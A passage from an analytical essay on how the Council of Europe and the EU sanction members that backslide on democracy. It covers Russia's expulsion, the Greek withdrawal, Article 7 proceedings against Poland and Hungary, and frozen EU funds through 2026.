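The legal basis was a little awkward, because Article 8 provides for expelling a state that ignores a request to withdraw, and Russia was already withdrawing. Buscemi, in *Outcasting the Aggressor*, notes that it is unclear whether the Council treated Russia's notice as valid. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* objects that Russia had no chance to defend itself. These are fair points about procedure, but it is hard to see what defence Russia could have offered three weeks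 into the invasion.

The Committee had a practical reason to hurry, since under Article 7 Russia's notice of withdrawal would have taken effect only on 31 December 2022. Russia would have remained a member for nine more months while at war with another member. Expulsion also made it harder for Russia to present its departure as its own choice, as it had done with the G8.

Expelling Russia quickly shortened the Convention's protection for the people it was supposed to help. The day before the expulsion, the secretariat explained in the Council of Europe's *Legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022) that the court can still judge a former member for anything it does in the six months after it leaves. For Russia, that period ended on 16 September 2022. If the Committee had let Russia's withdrawal take effect instead, Russians, and Ukrainians under Russian occupation,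 would have been protected until the end of June 2023.

According to the secretariat, Russia also remained bound by the court's final judgments and owed its dues up to the day it left, with interest. In practice the Council can no longer do much to enforce any of this. In June 2022 Russia passed a law against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March. When the Convention ceased to apply to Russia that September, more than 17,000 applications against the country were pending, and it had not fully carried out more than 2,000 earlier judgments. The court has continued to decide cases without Russia taking part. In July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine since 2014 and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner. These rulings provide an official record and may one day be a basis for claims, but victims have received hardly any money.

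The expulsion did not influence the war either, and few who voted for it can have expected it to. By 2022 most governments wanted Russia out whatever it did next. Many other organisations suspended or restricted Russia in the same months.

### Greece, 1969 to 1974

The Council had come close to expelling a member once before. Army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, and the Scandinavian countries and the Netherlands brought a case against the new regime under the Convention. In January 1969 the Assembly called for Greece's expulsion, and in May the Committee of Ministers gave the regime until December to return to democracy. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time investigated complaints under the Convention, found severe and widespread violations, and the press obtained its 1,200-page report that autumn. The outcry swayed even West Germany and Britain, which had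 been reluctant to expel an ally.

On 12 December 1969, at the meeting where the Committee was due to vote, the Greek foreign minister announced that Greece was withdrawing. Because the announcement came in the last three months of the year, Greek membership formally lasted until 31 December 1970. The regime had avoided a formal expulsion and could tell Greeks that it had chosen to leave. In Steininger's view, the general weakness of expulsion as a threat is that the more credible it becomes, the more likely the state is to leave first.

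The Greek regime fell in July 1974, after it had backed a coup in Cyprus and provoked a Turkish invasion of the island. Greece rejoined the Council that November. Steininger counts the case as a success, since the Council kept its authority and Greece eventually returned as a full member. I would give the Council less credit for Greece's return, because the Cyprus crisis brought the regime down. Still, Greece had to apply again because it had left, and its new civilian government wanted to be back among Europe's democracies. Russia would also have to apply again, and the members could then ask for the reforms that they did not insist on in 1996, but only if a future Russian government wants to return.

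### Azerbaijan and Georgia since 2024

Since Russia left, the Assembly's most serious disputes have been with Azerbaijan and Georgia. In September 2023 Azerbaijan, a member since 2001, retook Karabakh, a region that ethnic Armenians had controlled for three decades, and almost all the Armenians there fled. On 24 January 2024 the Assembly refused to ratify the Azerbaijani delegation's credentials by 76 votes to 10, with four abstentions, according to Vesti.az's *Азербайджан и ПАСЕ* (2026). The Assembly cited Azerbaijan's record on democracy and human rights as well as Karabakh, and complained that Azerbaijan had not invited it to observe the coming presidential election. Because of the concession to Russia in 2019, the Assembly could no longer accept the credentials and suspend only the vote, so it had to choose between full voting rights and no delegation at all.

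President Ilham Aliyev calls the decision a punishment for restoring Azerbaijan's sovereignty. He says the Assembly would have acted earlier if human rights had been the reason. He has a point about the timing, since his government had been jailing critics for years. In July 2026 he said Azerbaijan wanted normal relations but Strasbourg must take the first step. The Assembly's president, Petra Bayr, who is on Azerbaijan's blacklist, said the same month that she was waiting for a signal from Baku, according to Azadlıq Radiosu's *Azərbaycanın 'qara siyahı'sındakı AŞPA prezidenti*. Meanwhile, officials from the two sides were discussing how to restore cooperation on legal matters, as Azadlıq Radiosu's *Bakıya Avropa Şurasından gələn var* reported. These talks were possible because Azerbaijan remained a member of the Council after the Assembly refused its delegation's credentials.

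Georgia, which fought hard to keep the Russian delegation out in 2019, is now absent from the Assembly itself. In January 2025 the Assembly ratified the Georgian delegation's credentials but attached demands, and the delegation walked out. A later resolution reminded Georgia that taking part was an obligation, according to JAMnews' *PACE adopts new critical resolution on Georgia*. The Assembly has no way to enforce that obligation, and threatening to remove voting rights gives it no leverage over a delegation that has already left.

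The Georgian government has since asked the country's constitutional court to ban the main opposition parties. In *The functioning of democratic institutions in Georgia* (2026), adopted on 24 June, PACE warned that a ban would effectively create a one-party dictatorship and be incompatible with membership. It noted that Georgia had acted on none of its urgent recommendations. It also regretted that no government had used the tools the Convention already provides, such as suing Georgia in the Strasbourg court, as the Scandinavians and the Dutch did with Greece under the older system.

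They did not ask for the joint procedure by name and might have struggled to start it. The resolution passed by 83 votes to five, with four abstentions, according to Georgia Today's *PACE adopts resolution on Georgia, warns of continued democratic backsliding* (2026). The Assembly has 306 full members, so a recommendation to open the procedure would need at least 102 votes in favour. The 76 votes against Azerbaijan would also have fallen short. More members would presumably vote on such a serious decision, but judging by these figures, the Assembly still seems far from using its main new instrument.

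The request to ban the parties was still under review on 23 October 2026, according to the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities' *Georgia* (2026). Six days later, JAMnews' *Ban on opposition parties in Georgia could be challenged in Strasbourg court* (2026) reported that the Council's Secretary General, Alain Berset, thought a ban could end up before the human rights court. Bringing such a case would be much harder if Georgia had left the Council by then, so the members face the same difficulty they did with Russia in 2019. The government's opponents have the best claim to the court's protection, and they would lose it if the Council expelled Georgia.

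## Article 7: suspending a member's voting rights in the European Union

The European Union's treaties let a state leave, as Britain did in 2020, but give the other members no way to expel one. At most, they can use Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union to suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote in the Council, where national ministers adopt EU laws. The state would remain a member and would still have to obey EU law. No government has ever lost its vote under Article 7, which journalists call the EU's "nuclear option".

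### The three steps

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union protects the values listed in Article 2, which include democracy, the rule of law and human rights. It provides for three separate decisions.

| Decision | Who can propose it | Who takes it | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a clear risk of a serious breach | A third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission | The Council, with the Parliament's consent | Four fifths of the members |
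| There is a serious and persistent breach | A third of the member states or the Commission | The European Council, with the Parliament's consent | Unanimity minus one |
| The state loses certain rights | The treaty names no one | The Council | 72 per cent of the other states, with 65 per cent of their population |

The accused state does not vote at any stage. Of the other 26 members, 21 must agree to find a clear risk of a serious breach, and 19 must agree to a suspension. Between those two steps, the European Council, made up of the national leaders, decides whether a serious and persistent breach exists. Any leader except the accused state's can block that finding by voting against it, but not by abstaining. The Parliament gives its consent by two thirds of the votes cast, which must also be more than half of all its members.

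A finding of clear risk carries no penalty. Before making one, the Council must hear the state and may send it recommendations. The leaders could also skip this step and go straight to the second.

Sedelmeier points out in his 2016 article that the third step, punishing a breach, is fairly easy once the leaders have agreed that the breach exists. He suspects that this makes the agreement, which is the hard part, harder to reach. The treaty does not limit the sanctions to voting rights, so a leader who accepts that there is a breach cannot know whether a qualified majority will go on to take other measures, such as withholding money. A single ally of the accused state can block the finding of a breach in the EU, whereas two thirds of the governments were enough to suspend Russia from the Council of Europe.

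### Enlargement and Austria

In the 1990s the members, then 15, were planning to admit a large group of post-communist countries and wanted a safeguard in case democracy failed in one of them. The Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997, created what are now the second and third steps of the procedure. The governments were determined to keep full control of it, so they reserved the power to find a breach for themselves rather than giving it to a court.

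The first dispute concerned Austria, an older member. In February 2000 the Austrian People's Party formed a coalition with the radical-right Freedom Party. The other 14 governments jointly cut off bilateral political contacts with Austria and stopped supporting Austrian candidates for international posts. They did not use Article 7, which would not have applied because the new government had not yet had time to commit a persistent breach.

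That September three experts, whom the press called the "wise men", advised that the measures would become counterproductive if they continued, and the 14 lifted them. The experts also recommended a way to act earlier and more formally. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, added the finding of clear risk, which requires a hearing and a lower majority.

### Poland, 2017 to 2024

Nobody used the new step for more than a decade. When the liberal group in the European Parliament tried to start a vote against Hungary in October 2015, the Socialists agreed with the aim but refused to join. They expected the vote to fall short of the required majority and feared Viktor Orbán would treat the defeat as an acquittal.

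The Commission first acted against Poland, where the Law and Justice party (PiS) had come to power in late 2015 and quickly begun limiting the independence of the constitutional court and the public media. In January 2016 the Commission opened a formal dialogue, using a framework it had designed in 2014 as a stage before Article 7. It issued an opinion that June and several recommendations after that, but the Polish government continued limiting their independence. On 20 December 2017 the Commission proposed that the Council find a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values, but the Council held hearings and never voted on the proposal.

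PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office in December. The Commission withdrew its proposal the following May, largely because of what the new government intended to do. The government had presented a plan and promised to obey EU court rulings, but the main reforms of the courts had not taken effect, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, could veto its laws. Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, somewhat overstates the progress in writing that Tusk's government had brought Poland back into line with the Commission's requests on judicial independence by May 2024.

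### Hungary since 2018

The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary on 12 September 2018, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. The 448 votes reached the required two thirds only if abstentions were not counted. Hungary argued that they should have been, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected its challenge in 2021.

The Council waited a year before its first hearing. It held its seventh in June 2024 and its eighth in May 2025. After the ninth, on 21 October 2025, the Danish minister Marie Bjerre said that Hungary "continues to reject the concerns", according to Agence Europe's *“Hungary continues to reject concerns”, laments Marie Bjerre*. A month later, the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, told the Parliament that there had been no progress on most of the concerns, as bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*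 (2025) reported. During this time the Council did not vote on whether there was a clear risk. It also never sent Hungary recommendations, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026).

On 25 November 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution by 415 votes to 193, with 28 abstentions. According to its official summary, *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*, members described Hungary as a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy" and held the Council and the Commission partly responsible because they had not acted decisively. They argued that any further delay would mean that the Council was itself violating the rule of law. They called for the second step, which the Parliament cannot propose, although 415 votes would have been enough to consent to it, being more than two thirds of the votes cast. Members were less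 united about money, and they rejected a Greens amendment that would have frozen up to 100 per cent of Hungary's EU funds, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament deplores deteriorating situation in Hungary over respect for fundamental values*.

### Why the Council never voted

The usual explanation is that Hungary and Poland protected each other. In January 2016, nearly two years before the Commission proposed anything, Orbán announced that "Hungary will never support any sort of sanctions against Poland". Poland could do the same for Hungary, so the EU could not take the second step against either. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele suggested accusing the two governments at the same time so that neither could vote on the other. But the treaty excludes only "the Member State in question" from voting, and it is unclear whether that would cover two states in separate cases.

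But this pact cannot explain why the Council did not vote on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. Blocking that decision takes six governments, and Hungary and Poland were only two, so other governments must have been unwilling as well.

Some were protecting a party ally. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest political family in the EU, until 2021. PiS was not a member, but its main rival at home, Tusk's Civic Platform, was. This may partly explain why the Commission acted against Poland after two years of PiS government but never proposed Article 7 against Hungary, where Fidesz had been in power since 2010. But most of the EPP's members in the Parliament voted against Fidesz in 2018.

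Other governments worried about the precedent, since a procedure that worked against Hungary might later work against them. They also faced the problem that had stopped the Socialists in 2015. A failed vote would have looked like an acquittal, and a successful one would have led to a second step that everyone expected to fail. Governments could avoid both outcomes by holding another hearing.

The balance shifted once Poland changed sides. By April 2025 the Polish minister Adam Szłapka, whose country held the Council's presidency, was defending the rule of law in the Parliament's debate on Hungary, as Eunews' *Europe is getting fed up with Viktor Orbán* (2025) reported. The following month 20 governments signed a declaration against Hungary's anti-LGBTI+ legislation, according to the Greens/EFA group, one fewer than a finding of clear risk would have needed. Fewer would probably have voted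 for such a finding, since signing a declaration is much easier than voting to censure a fellow member, but this first step no longer looked impossible. The second step still did, because Robert Fico, who had returned to power in Slovakia in 2023, had already promised to oppose any punishment of Hungary.

### Whether a suspension would have changed anything

A suspension might not have changed Orbán's behaviour even if the other governments had agreed on it. Sedelmeier concluded in 2016, from the example of Mečiar's Slovakia, that material sanctions are least effective where the breaches are most serious.

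Article 7 cannot show whether he was right, because the EU never imposed the sanction and Orbán had little reason to expect it. In the earlier model's terms, *q* was close to zero, so a government with a small *c* might have defied the EU just as Orbán did.

The money that the EU withheld under other rules is a better test. By November 2025 the Commission had suspended about €18 billion, of which Hungary had permanently lost €1 billion. Yet Liberties (2026), a civil liberties network, classed the Hungarian government as a "dismantler" of the rule of law for its conduct in 2025. Hungary did change some rules on its courts to obtain part of the money, which fits Sedelmeier's suggestion that such a government may give up part of its system for money, but not all of it.

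Poland also fits the pattern of sanctions weakening as breaches get worse, though more loosely. PiS never had the votes to rewrite the constitution, so its grip on power was weaker than Orbán's. In 2022 it abolished a disciplinary chamber for judges while the Court of Justice was fining Poland €1 million a day and the Commission was withholding funds, but it kept control over judicial appointments, which mattered more. Neither country contradicts the pattern, but two cases are too few to establish it.

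The investigative site Vsquare, cited by bne IntelliNews, reported that Orbán had come to see the procedure as a genuine danger. Sources close to the government said he feared that a move to suspend Hungary's vote would let the opposition Tisza party turn the 2026 election into a referendum on EU membership. If so, sanctions can threaten an illiberal leader through voters, as long as elections remain competitive enough for the leader to lose. Orbán still did not change course. bne IntelliNews' *LIBE’s fact-finding delegation in rule of law visit met with hostility* observed that the procedure isolated Hungary but also let Fidesz use the Commission as a scapegoat.

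Hungary had another reason to keep its vote. Many EU foreign policy decisions require unanimity, and the European Parliament accused Hungary of using its veto over aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia to extract concessions in the rule-of-law dispute. Suspending Hungary's voting rights would have stopped Orbán from using membership as leverage over the other members, even if it had not restored the independence of Hungarian courts.

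### The push to close the Hungarian case

Tisza won 141 seats in the final count of the April election, according to Wahl's *Hungary* (2026), and Péter Magyar became prime minister on 9 May 2026. Within weeks he asked Ireland, which was about to take over the Council's presidency, to help end the Article 7 procedure. In June, after talks with the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, he said it could be over by October, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026).

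Hungarian human rights groups, which had spent years documenting Orbán's abuses, asked the EU not to close the case yet. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners reviewed 13 areas, from the courts to the rights of Roma, and found that the new government had made many promises but passed few of the laws needed to keep them. They also warned that the opposition's victory did not prove the electoral system was fair. On 16 June the ministers heard the new government's plans and left the case open.

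Hungary has since joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. In July its parliament amended the constitution to restore the constitutional court's full jurisdiction and its right to choose its own president. The same amendment immediately removed the head of state, Tamás Sulyok, and set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended the terms of four of them. Orbán had also used an age limit to remove judges. The new limit restores an earlier rule and affects far fewer people, but a two-thirds majority still removed office-holders whom its opponents had chosen. The Helsinki Committee had warned in June that democracy could not depend for long on the self-restraint of such a majority.

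Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who leads the Parliament's work on Hungary, has a checklist for closing the case. It includes repealing the 2021 law that restricts children's access to books, films and other content about homosexuality or gender transition. Genovese reported that, as of early September, the government had neither repealed the law nor said it would. Repeal may be one of the more politically damaging items for Magyar, who leads a centre-right party and won over many former Fidesz voters.

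The government has to deal with the law in any case, because on 21 April the Court of Justice ruled that it violated EU law, including Article 2. This was the first time the court had found a breach of the EU's basic values as such. The Commission had brought the case as an ordinary infringement procedure, so it needed no vote in the Council. The judges limited this route to breaches that are "manifest and particularly serious", but the Commission can now establish some of the worst violations without first persuading the 21 or 26 governments that Article 7 requires.

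Ending the procedure takes a two-thirds majority in the Parliament. Genovese puts this at 480 of the 719 members, which assumes that everyone votes. Fewer would be enough if the Parliament counts only the votes cast, as it did when it opened the case. The EPP, with 184 members, wants to close the case and maintains in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's values. The EPP once protected Orbán and is now trying to help his successor, whose party, Tisza, is a member. The groups further to the right, with almost 200 members, never accepted the procedure and will probably vote to end it too.

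Together they have about 380 votes, so the outcome depends on the Socialists and the liberals. In September both groups acknowledged Hungary's progress but asked for a thorough assessment first. According to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026), on 7 December the Socialists were demanding further democratic reforms, and the question had become part of the bargaining over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle. Strik expects the report on Hungary in early 2027.

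### Two procedures and four elections

Each government faced two national elections while its procedure was open. PiS won in 2019 and lost power in 2023. Fidesz won in 2022, with another two-thirds majority, and lost in 2026. An open procedure is therefore not enough to turn voters against a government. By the second election in each country, the EU was also withholding money, but prices had risen sharply, and in Hungary the opposition had found a much stronger leader, so the EU's effect on the votes, if any, is hard to determine.

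The elections changed how much Hungary's government stood to gain from ending the procedure. To have the case closed, Orbán would have had to give up much of the system that kept Fidesz in power. Magyar wants it closed and has already promised most of what the EU is asking for. The other members can therefore demand something in return, much as they could when Hungary was a candidate. Magyar's government needs less pressure than Orbán's did, but this leverage may still matter for the reforms that Magyar would rather avoid.

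The EU can also give up its leverage too soon. Wahl cites the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, who argue that the Commission released Poland's money too quickly after the 2023 election and should insist this time on laws that are in force and working. The same argument applies to Article 7. A longer procedure might not have helped in Poland, where the obstacle was a president with no interest in Tusk's success. But in Hungary, Magyar's party has the votes to pass any law it likes, so keeping the procedure open is more likely to produce results. If the Parliament closes the case and a later government starts dismantling the courts again, the EU will need a new proposal and the 21 votes in the Council that it failed to find in eight years.

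## Frozen EU funds in Hungary and Poland

The EU has found it much easier to withhold a member's money than to suspend its vote. From 2021 it held back funds from Hungary and Poland under three sets of rules. One friendly government could block a suspension of voting rights under Article 7, but it could not block a decision under any of these rules. Both countries had a lot to lose, since Poland receives more from the EU budget than any other member and Hungary receives a great deal for its size.

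### Three ways to stop a payment

The conditionality regulation, adopted in December 2020, covers the whole EU budget. To use it, the European Commission must show that a breach of the rule of law harms the budget, or seriously risks harming it, in a "sufficiently direct way". The Commission then proposes a measure, such as suspending part of a country's funds, and the Council decides by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A sanctioned government must keep paying the firms, farmers and students whom EU programmes support, so the cost is supposed to fall on its own budget.

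Under the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, each government agreed a plan of reforms and investments with the EU, divided into milestones. The Commission pays only after finding that the government has met them. Hungary had to meet 27 milestones on corruption, auditing and the courts before it could receive any regular payment. Poland had to change the way it disciplined judges. Skóra (2025), in *What future for rule of law protection*, calls this positive conditionality, in contrast to the negative conditionality of the regulation. The difference matters most when governments cannot agree to use the regulation, because the EU then keeps paying the money it covers, whereas recovery money is withheld until the Commission is satisfied.

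Cohesion funds pay for roads, railways and other projects, mainly in poorer regions. Under rules adopted in 2021, a country that receives them must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If it does not, it can still start projects and send in the bills, but the Commission will not reimburse them. The Commission decides this without a vote in the Council. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), the Commission found in 2022 that Hungary fell short because of problems with judicial independence, academic freedom, the right to asylum and the "child protection law" that restricts content about homosexuality.

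Hungary and Poland had asked the Court of Justice to annul the conditionality regulation, arguing that it allowed the EU to impose Article 7 sanctions without Article 7's safeguards. The court dismissed both cases on 16 February 2022. It held that the EU may protect its budget against breaches of the rule of law if there is a genuine link between the breach and the budget, and if the measures are proportionate to the breach's effect on the budget. The regulation could not be used to punish breaches for their own sake.

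The ruling let the Commission go ahead, but it also confirmed that the regulation applies only when a government's conduct puts EU money at risk. That covers rigging public tenders but usually not taking over television stations, so the Council could not have used the regulation to make Orbán restore a free press. When it acted against Hungary that December, it cited problems with public procurement, conflicts of interest and weak prosecution of corruption.

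### The sums frozen and released

The Commission opened the case against Hungary in April 2022, shortly after Fidesz won another two-thirds majority, and in September it proposed suspending about €7.5 billion. Hungary offered 17 remedies, including a new anti-corruption body, the Integrity Authority. In November the Commission concluded that the government had not carried them out properly, and the Council then suspended about €6.3 billion. The Council also stopped new EU grants to universities run by public interest trusts, foundations whose boards Orbán's government had filled with allies. Those universities lost access to the Erasmus+ student exchanges and the Horizon Europe research programme.

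| Date | Decision or event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | The Council suspends part of Hungary's cohesion funds under the conditionality regulation | €6.3 billion |
| 13 December 2023 | The Commission releases other cohesion funds to Hungary, citing reforms of the courts | €10.2 billion |
| February 2024 | The Commission unblocks Poland's recovery and cohesion funds | Up to €137 billion |
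| End of 2024 | Part of the money suspended in 2022 expires | About €1 billion |
| End of 2025 | Another part probably expires | About €1.1 billion |
| 13 October 2026 | The Council restores what is left of the money suspended in 2022 | €4.2 billion |
| 20 November 2026 | The Commission finds that Hungary has met 126 of 127 recovery milestones | Up to €10 billion, less a deduction |

According to Xinhua's figures, the Council restored €2.1 billion less than it had suspended. Under the regulation, money suspended from one year's budget expires if the Council does not restore it within two years. Hungary lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024, and the remaining gap suggests that it lost a similar amount a year later.

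The expiry rule makes a suspension much more costly. At the earlier discount factor of 0.9 a year, a payment that comes three years late loses about 27 per cent of its value to the government, while one that expires loses all of it. Orbán himself lost the full value even of the delayed money, because it came back under his successor.

Estimates of the total frozen differ because some include loans and money that the EU later released. Kim Lane Scheppele puts the total for Hungary at €36 billion, according to The Europe Center's *Guarding Democracy from Within*. In July 2025 Skóra counted €19.3 billion still blocked, about half of it from the recovery fund. By June 2026 the figure was €16.4 billion, according to Euronews' *Hungary submits revised EU recovery plan as MEPs demand transparency* (2026). That matches the sum of €10 billion of recovery money, the €4.2 billion that the Council restored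 in October, and €2.2 billion of cohesion money. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had said in May that steps on academic freedom would unlock the €2.2 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026).

Poland's EU funds were frozen because its government had not met the recovery fund's milestones or the Charter condition on cohesion funds. The Council never used the conditionality regulation against Poland. Tusk took office on 13 December 2023, and the Commission released the €137 billion less than three months later. The money consisted of roughly €60 billion in recovery grants and loans and €76.5 billion in cohesion funds, and Poland could not have spent most of the total by then anyway. Skóra attributes the release to the new government's commitment to repair the courts.

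Magyar's government had less time than Tusk's, because the recovery fund was about to close. Countries had to meet their last milestones by 31 August 2026 and apply for payment by 30 September. On 9 June, a month after taking office, the government told the EU that Orbán's plan was no longer achievable and submitted a new one. The Commission had approved it by 19 June (Zsiros, 2026, *EU Commission approves Hungary's revised €10bn recovery plan*), and the Council approved it in July. On 31 August Hungary said it had met every milestone.

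The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision amending the Implementing Decision of 15 December 2022* (2026) sets out Hungary's promises. The Integrity Authority could step in wherever other authorities failed to act against fraud. Courts could review a prosecutor's decision to drop a corruption case. An elected council of judges would have a binding say on judicial appointments, and public authorities could no longer challenge final judgments before the constitutional court. Orbán's parliament had already passed some of the judicial changes in 2023, so the new government had fewer left to make.

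The one milestone that Hungary only partly met was a report evaluating certain tax rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). Hungary has two months to respond, and the Commission will reduce the payment if it is not satisfied. Sources expect the penalty to be "minimal", according to Euronews' *EU Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn recovery fund payment* (2026).

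The closing date made the threat credible, since no later Commission could have restored the money. But it also put pressure on the Commission, which would have had to explain why a government trying to undo Orbán's work should lose €10 billion because of his delays. The near-perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of reform than it looks, as the milestones came from a plan that both sides had finished weeks earlier and badly wanted to succeed.

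### Why the EU started to withhold money

The EU's material sanctions began in 2021, when the Commission withheld approval of both countries' recovery plans and the Court of Justice began fining Poland. Sedelmeier and Michael Blauberger attribute the change to voters in other member states and to the two governments' disruption of common policies.

Once those voters began to care about backsliding, mainstream parties in their countries could win votes by supporting sanctions and lose them by protecting Orbán. The disruption, which Blauberger and Sedelmeier call a negative spillover between governments, persuaded politicians to support sanctions even if they had never been keen to defend democracy in another country.

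They present evidence that both things happened, which makes their explanation plausible but does not rule out others. The simplest alternative is that the EU acquired new tools, since before 2021 it had no recovery fund to withhold and no conditionality regulation. But governments had to create those tools, and this alternative does not explain why they agreed to do so in 2020 after refusing for years. Money was probably part of the reason. The EU was going to borrow hundreds of billions of euros for the recovery fund on behalf of all its members, and the Netherlands and other net contributors wanted to control how governments spent the money. Dutch politicians could support conditions for that reason even if they had no view on Hungarian judges.

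Fidesz's departure from the European People's Party (EPP) in March 2021 also made sanctions easier. The departure fits the explanation based on voters, because by then Orbán had become an embarrassment to EPP members in other countries.

### The veto as counter-leverage

A member under sanction still has a vote, so it can retaliate in a way that a candidate cannot. When the EU needed unanimity, Orbán could trade his consent for money, and he had more opportunities to do so after Russia invaded Ukraine.

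In November 2020, before the regulation was in force, Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's seven-year budget and recovery fund, together worth €1.8 trillion, because of the new conditions. They lifted the veto in December, after the other leaders promised that the Commission would not propose measures until the Court of Justice had ruled. The text of the regulation did not change, but the Commission opened its case against Hungary only after the country's 2022 election.

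In December 2022 Hungary was holding up an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and an EU law on a minimum tax for large companies. The governments settled these disputes and Hungary's funding together. Hungary dropped its objections, the Council approved Hungary's recovery plan just before a deadline that would have cost it most of the grants, and the suspension fell from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion. The official reason for the reduction was that Hungary had carried out some of its remedies, but the timing suggests that the veto helped.

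The largest release came a year later, on 13 December 2023, when the Commission decided that Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence, making it eligible for about €10.2 billion. The EU's leaders met the next day to decide whether to open accession talks with Ukraine. Orbán had promised to say no, but he left the room and let the other 26 agree without him. The Commission maintained that Hungary had passed the judicial laws it had asked for and that the rules obliged the Commission to respond. *EU Advocate General* (2026), by Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, presents the release as the prelude to Orbán's change of position, and Scheppele says the Commission acted for geopolitical reasons.

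If it was a bargain, the EU got little for its money, because Hungary could use its veto again on the next decision. That same night Orbán blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, and he kept it blocked until February 2024. Hungary then held up the next steps in Ukraine's accession for two years, until June 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine’s EU accession bid* (2026). It blocked another €6.6 billion of support from an EU military fund for about as long, Kyiv Post reported.

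Hungary also used vetoes for purposes unrelated to frozen funds. Early in 2026 it blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, citing the interruption of Russian oil deliveries through the Druzhba pipeline. That dispute ended on 23 April, eleven days after Orbán lost the election (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). Some Hungarian vetoes may have been aimed mainly at voters at home.

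If Blauberger and Sedelmeier are right, this counter-leverage also hurt Hungary. Each veto gave the other member states a reason to make concessions at the time, but it also made them less willing to protect Orbán and keener to find ways around him. Every workaround reduced what Hungary could get in return for its vote. In December 2025, for example, the other states used an emergency clause, which needs only a qualified majority, to keep Russia's assets frozen without asking for Hungary's consent every six months.

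### Parliament's case against the 2023 release

In March 2024, the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul the €10.2 billion decision. It argued that the Commission had misjudged the Hungarian reforms, given no proper reasons and misused its powers.

Tamara Ćapeta, the advocate general who advised the court on the case, agreed with most of this in February 2026. In her opinion, once the Commission has set specific conditions for a payment, it may not release the money until the country has met each of them. She found that the Commission had released the money before some of the Hungarian reforms were in force or being applied, and had not explained why. It had not properly examined the changes to the supreme court or the rules on appointing constitutional judges, and had paid too little attention to other Hungarian laws that could cancel out the reforms. She added that because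 public money was involved, the Commission owed an explanation to EU citizens as well as to Hungary.

She rejected the claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because Parliament had not substantiated it. The suspected bargain over Ukraine therefore remains unproven, but on her argument the release would have been unlawful whatever the motive.

Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion does not bind the court, and the judges had not ruled in August 2026, when eucrim's *Case C-225/24* listed only the application and the opinion. If they agree with her, the Commission will have to replace its decision. Hungary has already received the money, and Orbán called repaying it "absurd", according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment ‘absurd’ as EU court opinion questions EUR 10 billion*. Any repayment would now fall to Magyar's government, which did not benefit from the original decision.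 The Commission could probably avoid requiring repayment by reassessing the reforms as they stand today.

The case matters more for later decisions. If conditions bind the Commission as well as the member state, the Commission is less free to exchange money for a vote, and a veto becomes less valuable. A government that complies can also be surer of being paid. But the Commission could no longer reward promises, as it did in Poland two months after the Hungarian release. That decision also looks hard to defend by Ćapeta's standard.

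### Whether the freeze worked

The freeze did little to change what Orbán and PiS did in office. Skóra estimates that Poland lost about €320 million in fines over its disciplinary rules without fully complying. Hungary let €1 billion expire at the end of 2024 rather than meet the remaining conditions, and partly replaced the money by borrowing €1 billion from Chinese banks that year. A loan is worth much less than a grant of the same size, but it helps a government through a difficult year.

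Both governments did make some concessions, however. Hungary passed its judicial law in 2023. Early that year, PiS passed a law to move disciplinary cases against judges to another court, hoping to release the recovery money. President Duda sent it to the constitutional tribunal, whose judges were arguing over who presided and did not rule before the election. In February 2026, Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) linked to a newer report that Orbán's government was quietly adapting to Brussels' expectations.

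The better argument for the freeze is that it helped change the governments. Scheppele believes it contributed to the opposition's victory in Poland in 2023 and fuelled the new challenge to Orbán. Tusk and Magyar both campaigned on recovering the money, and voters could see what their government's quarrel with Brussels was costing. At the time of the Hungarian election about €18 billion was still frozen, roughly 9 per cent of Hungary's annual economic output. Over a seven-year budget, that is a little more than 1 per cent a year, a lot for an economy that had barely grown since 2022.

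Sceptics can point to other problems that both governments faced. Inflation passed 25 per cent in Hungary in early 2023, the highest rate in the EU, and 18 per cent in Poland. Governing parties also lost elections in Slovakia in 2023 and the Czech Republic in 2025, after high inflation but without any freeze. In Poland, a near-total ban on abortion had turned many younger voters against PiS. Fidesz ran into serious trouble in February 2024, when President Katalin Novák resigned over her pardon of a man who had helped cover up child abuse. Magyar entered politics during that scandal. The scandal came more than a year after the Council suspended the €6.3 billion and only eight weeks after the Commission released the €10.2 billion, so the freeze is unlikely to have started Fidesz's decline.

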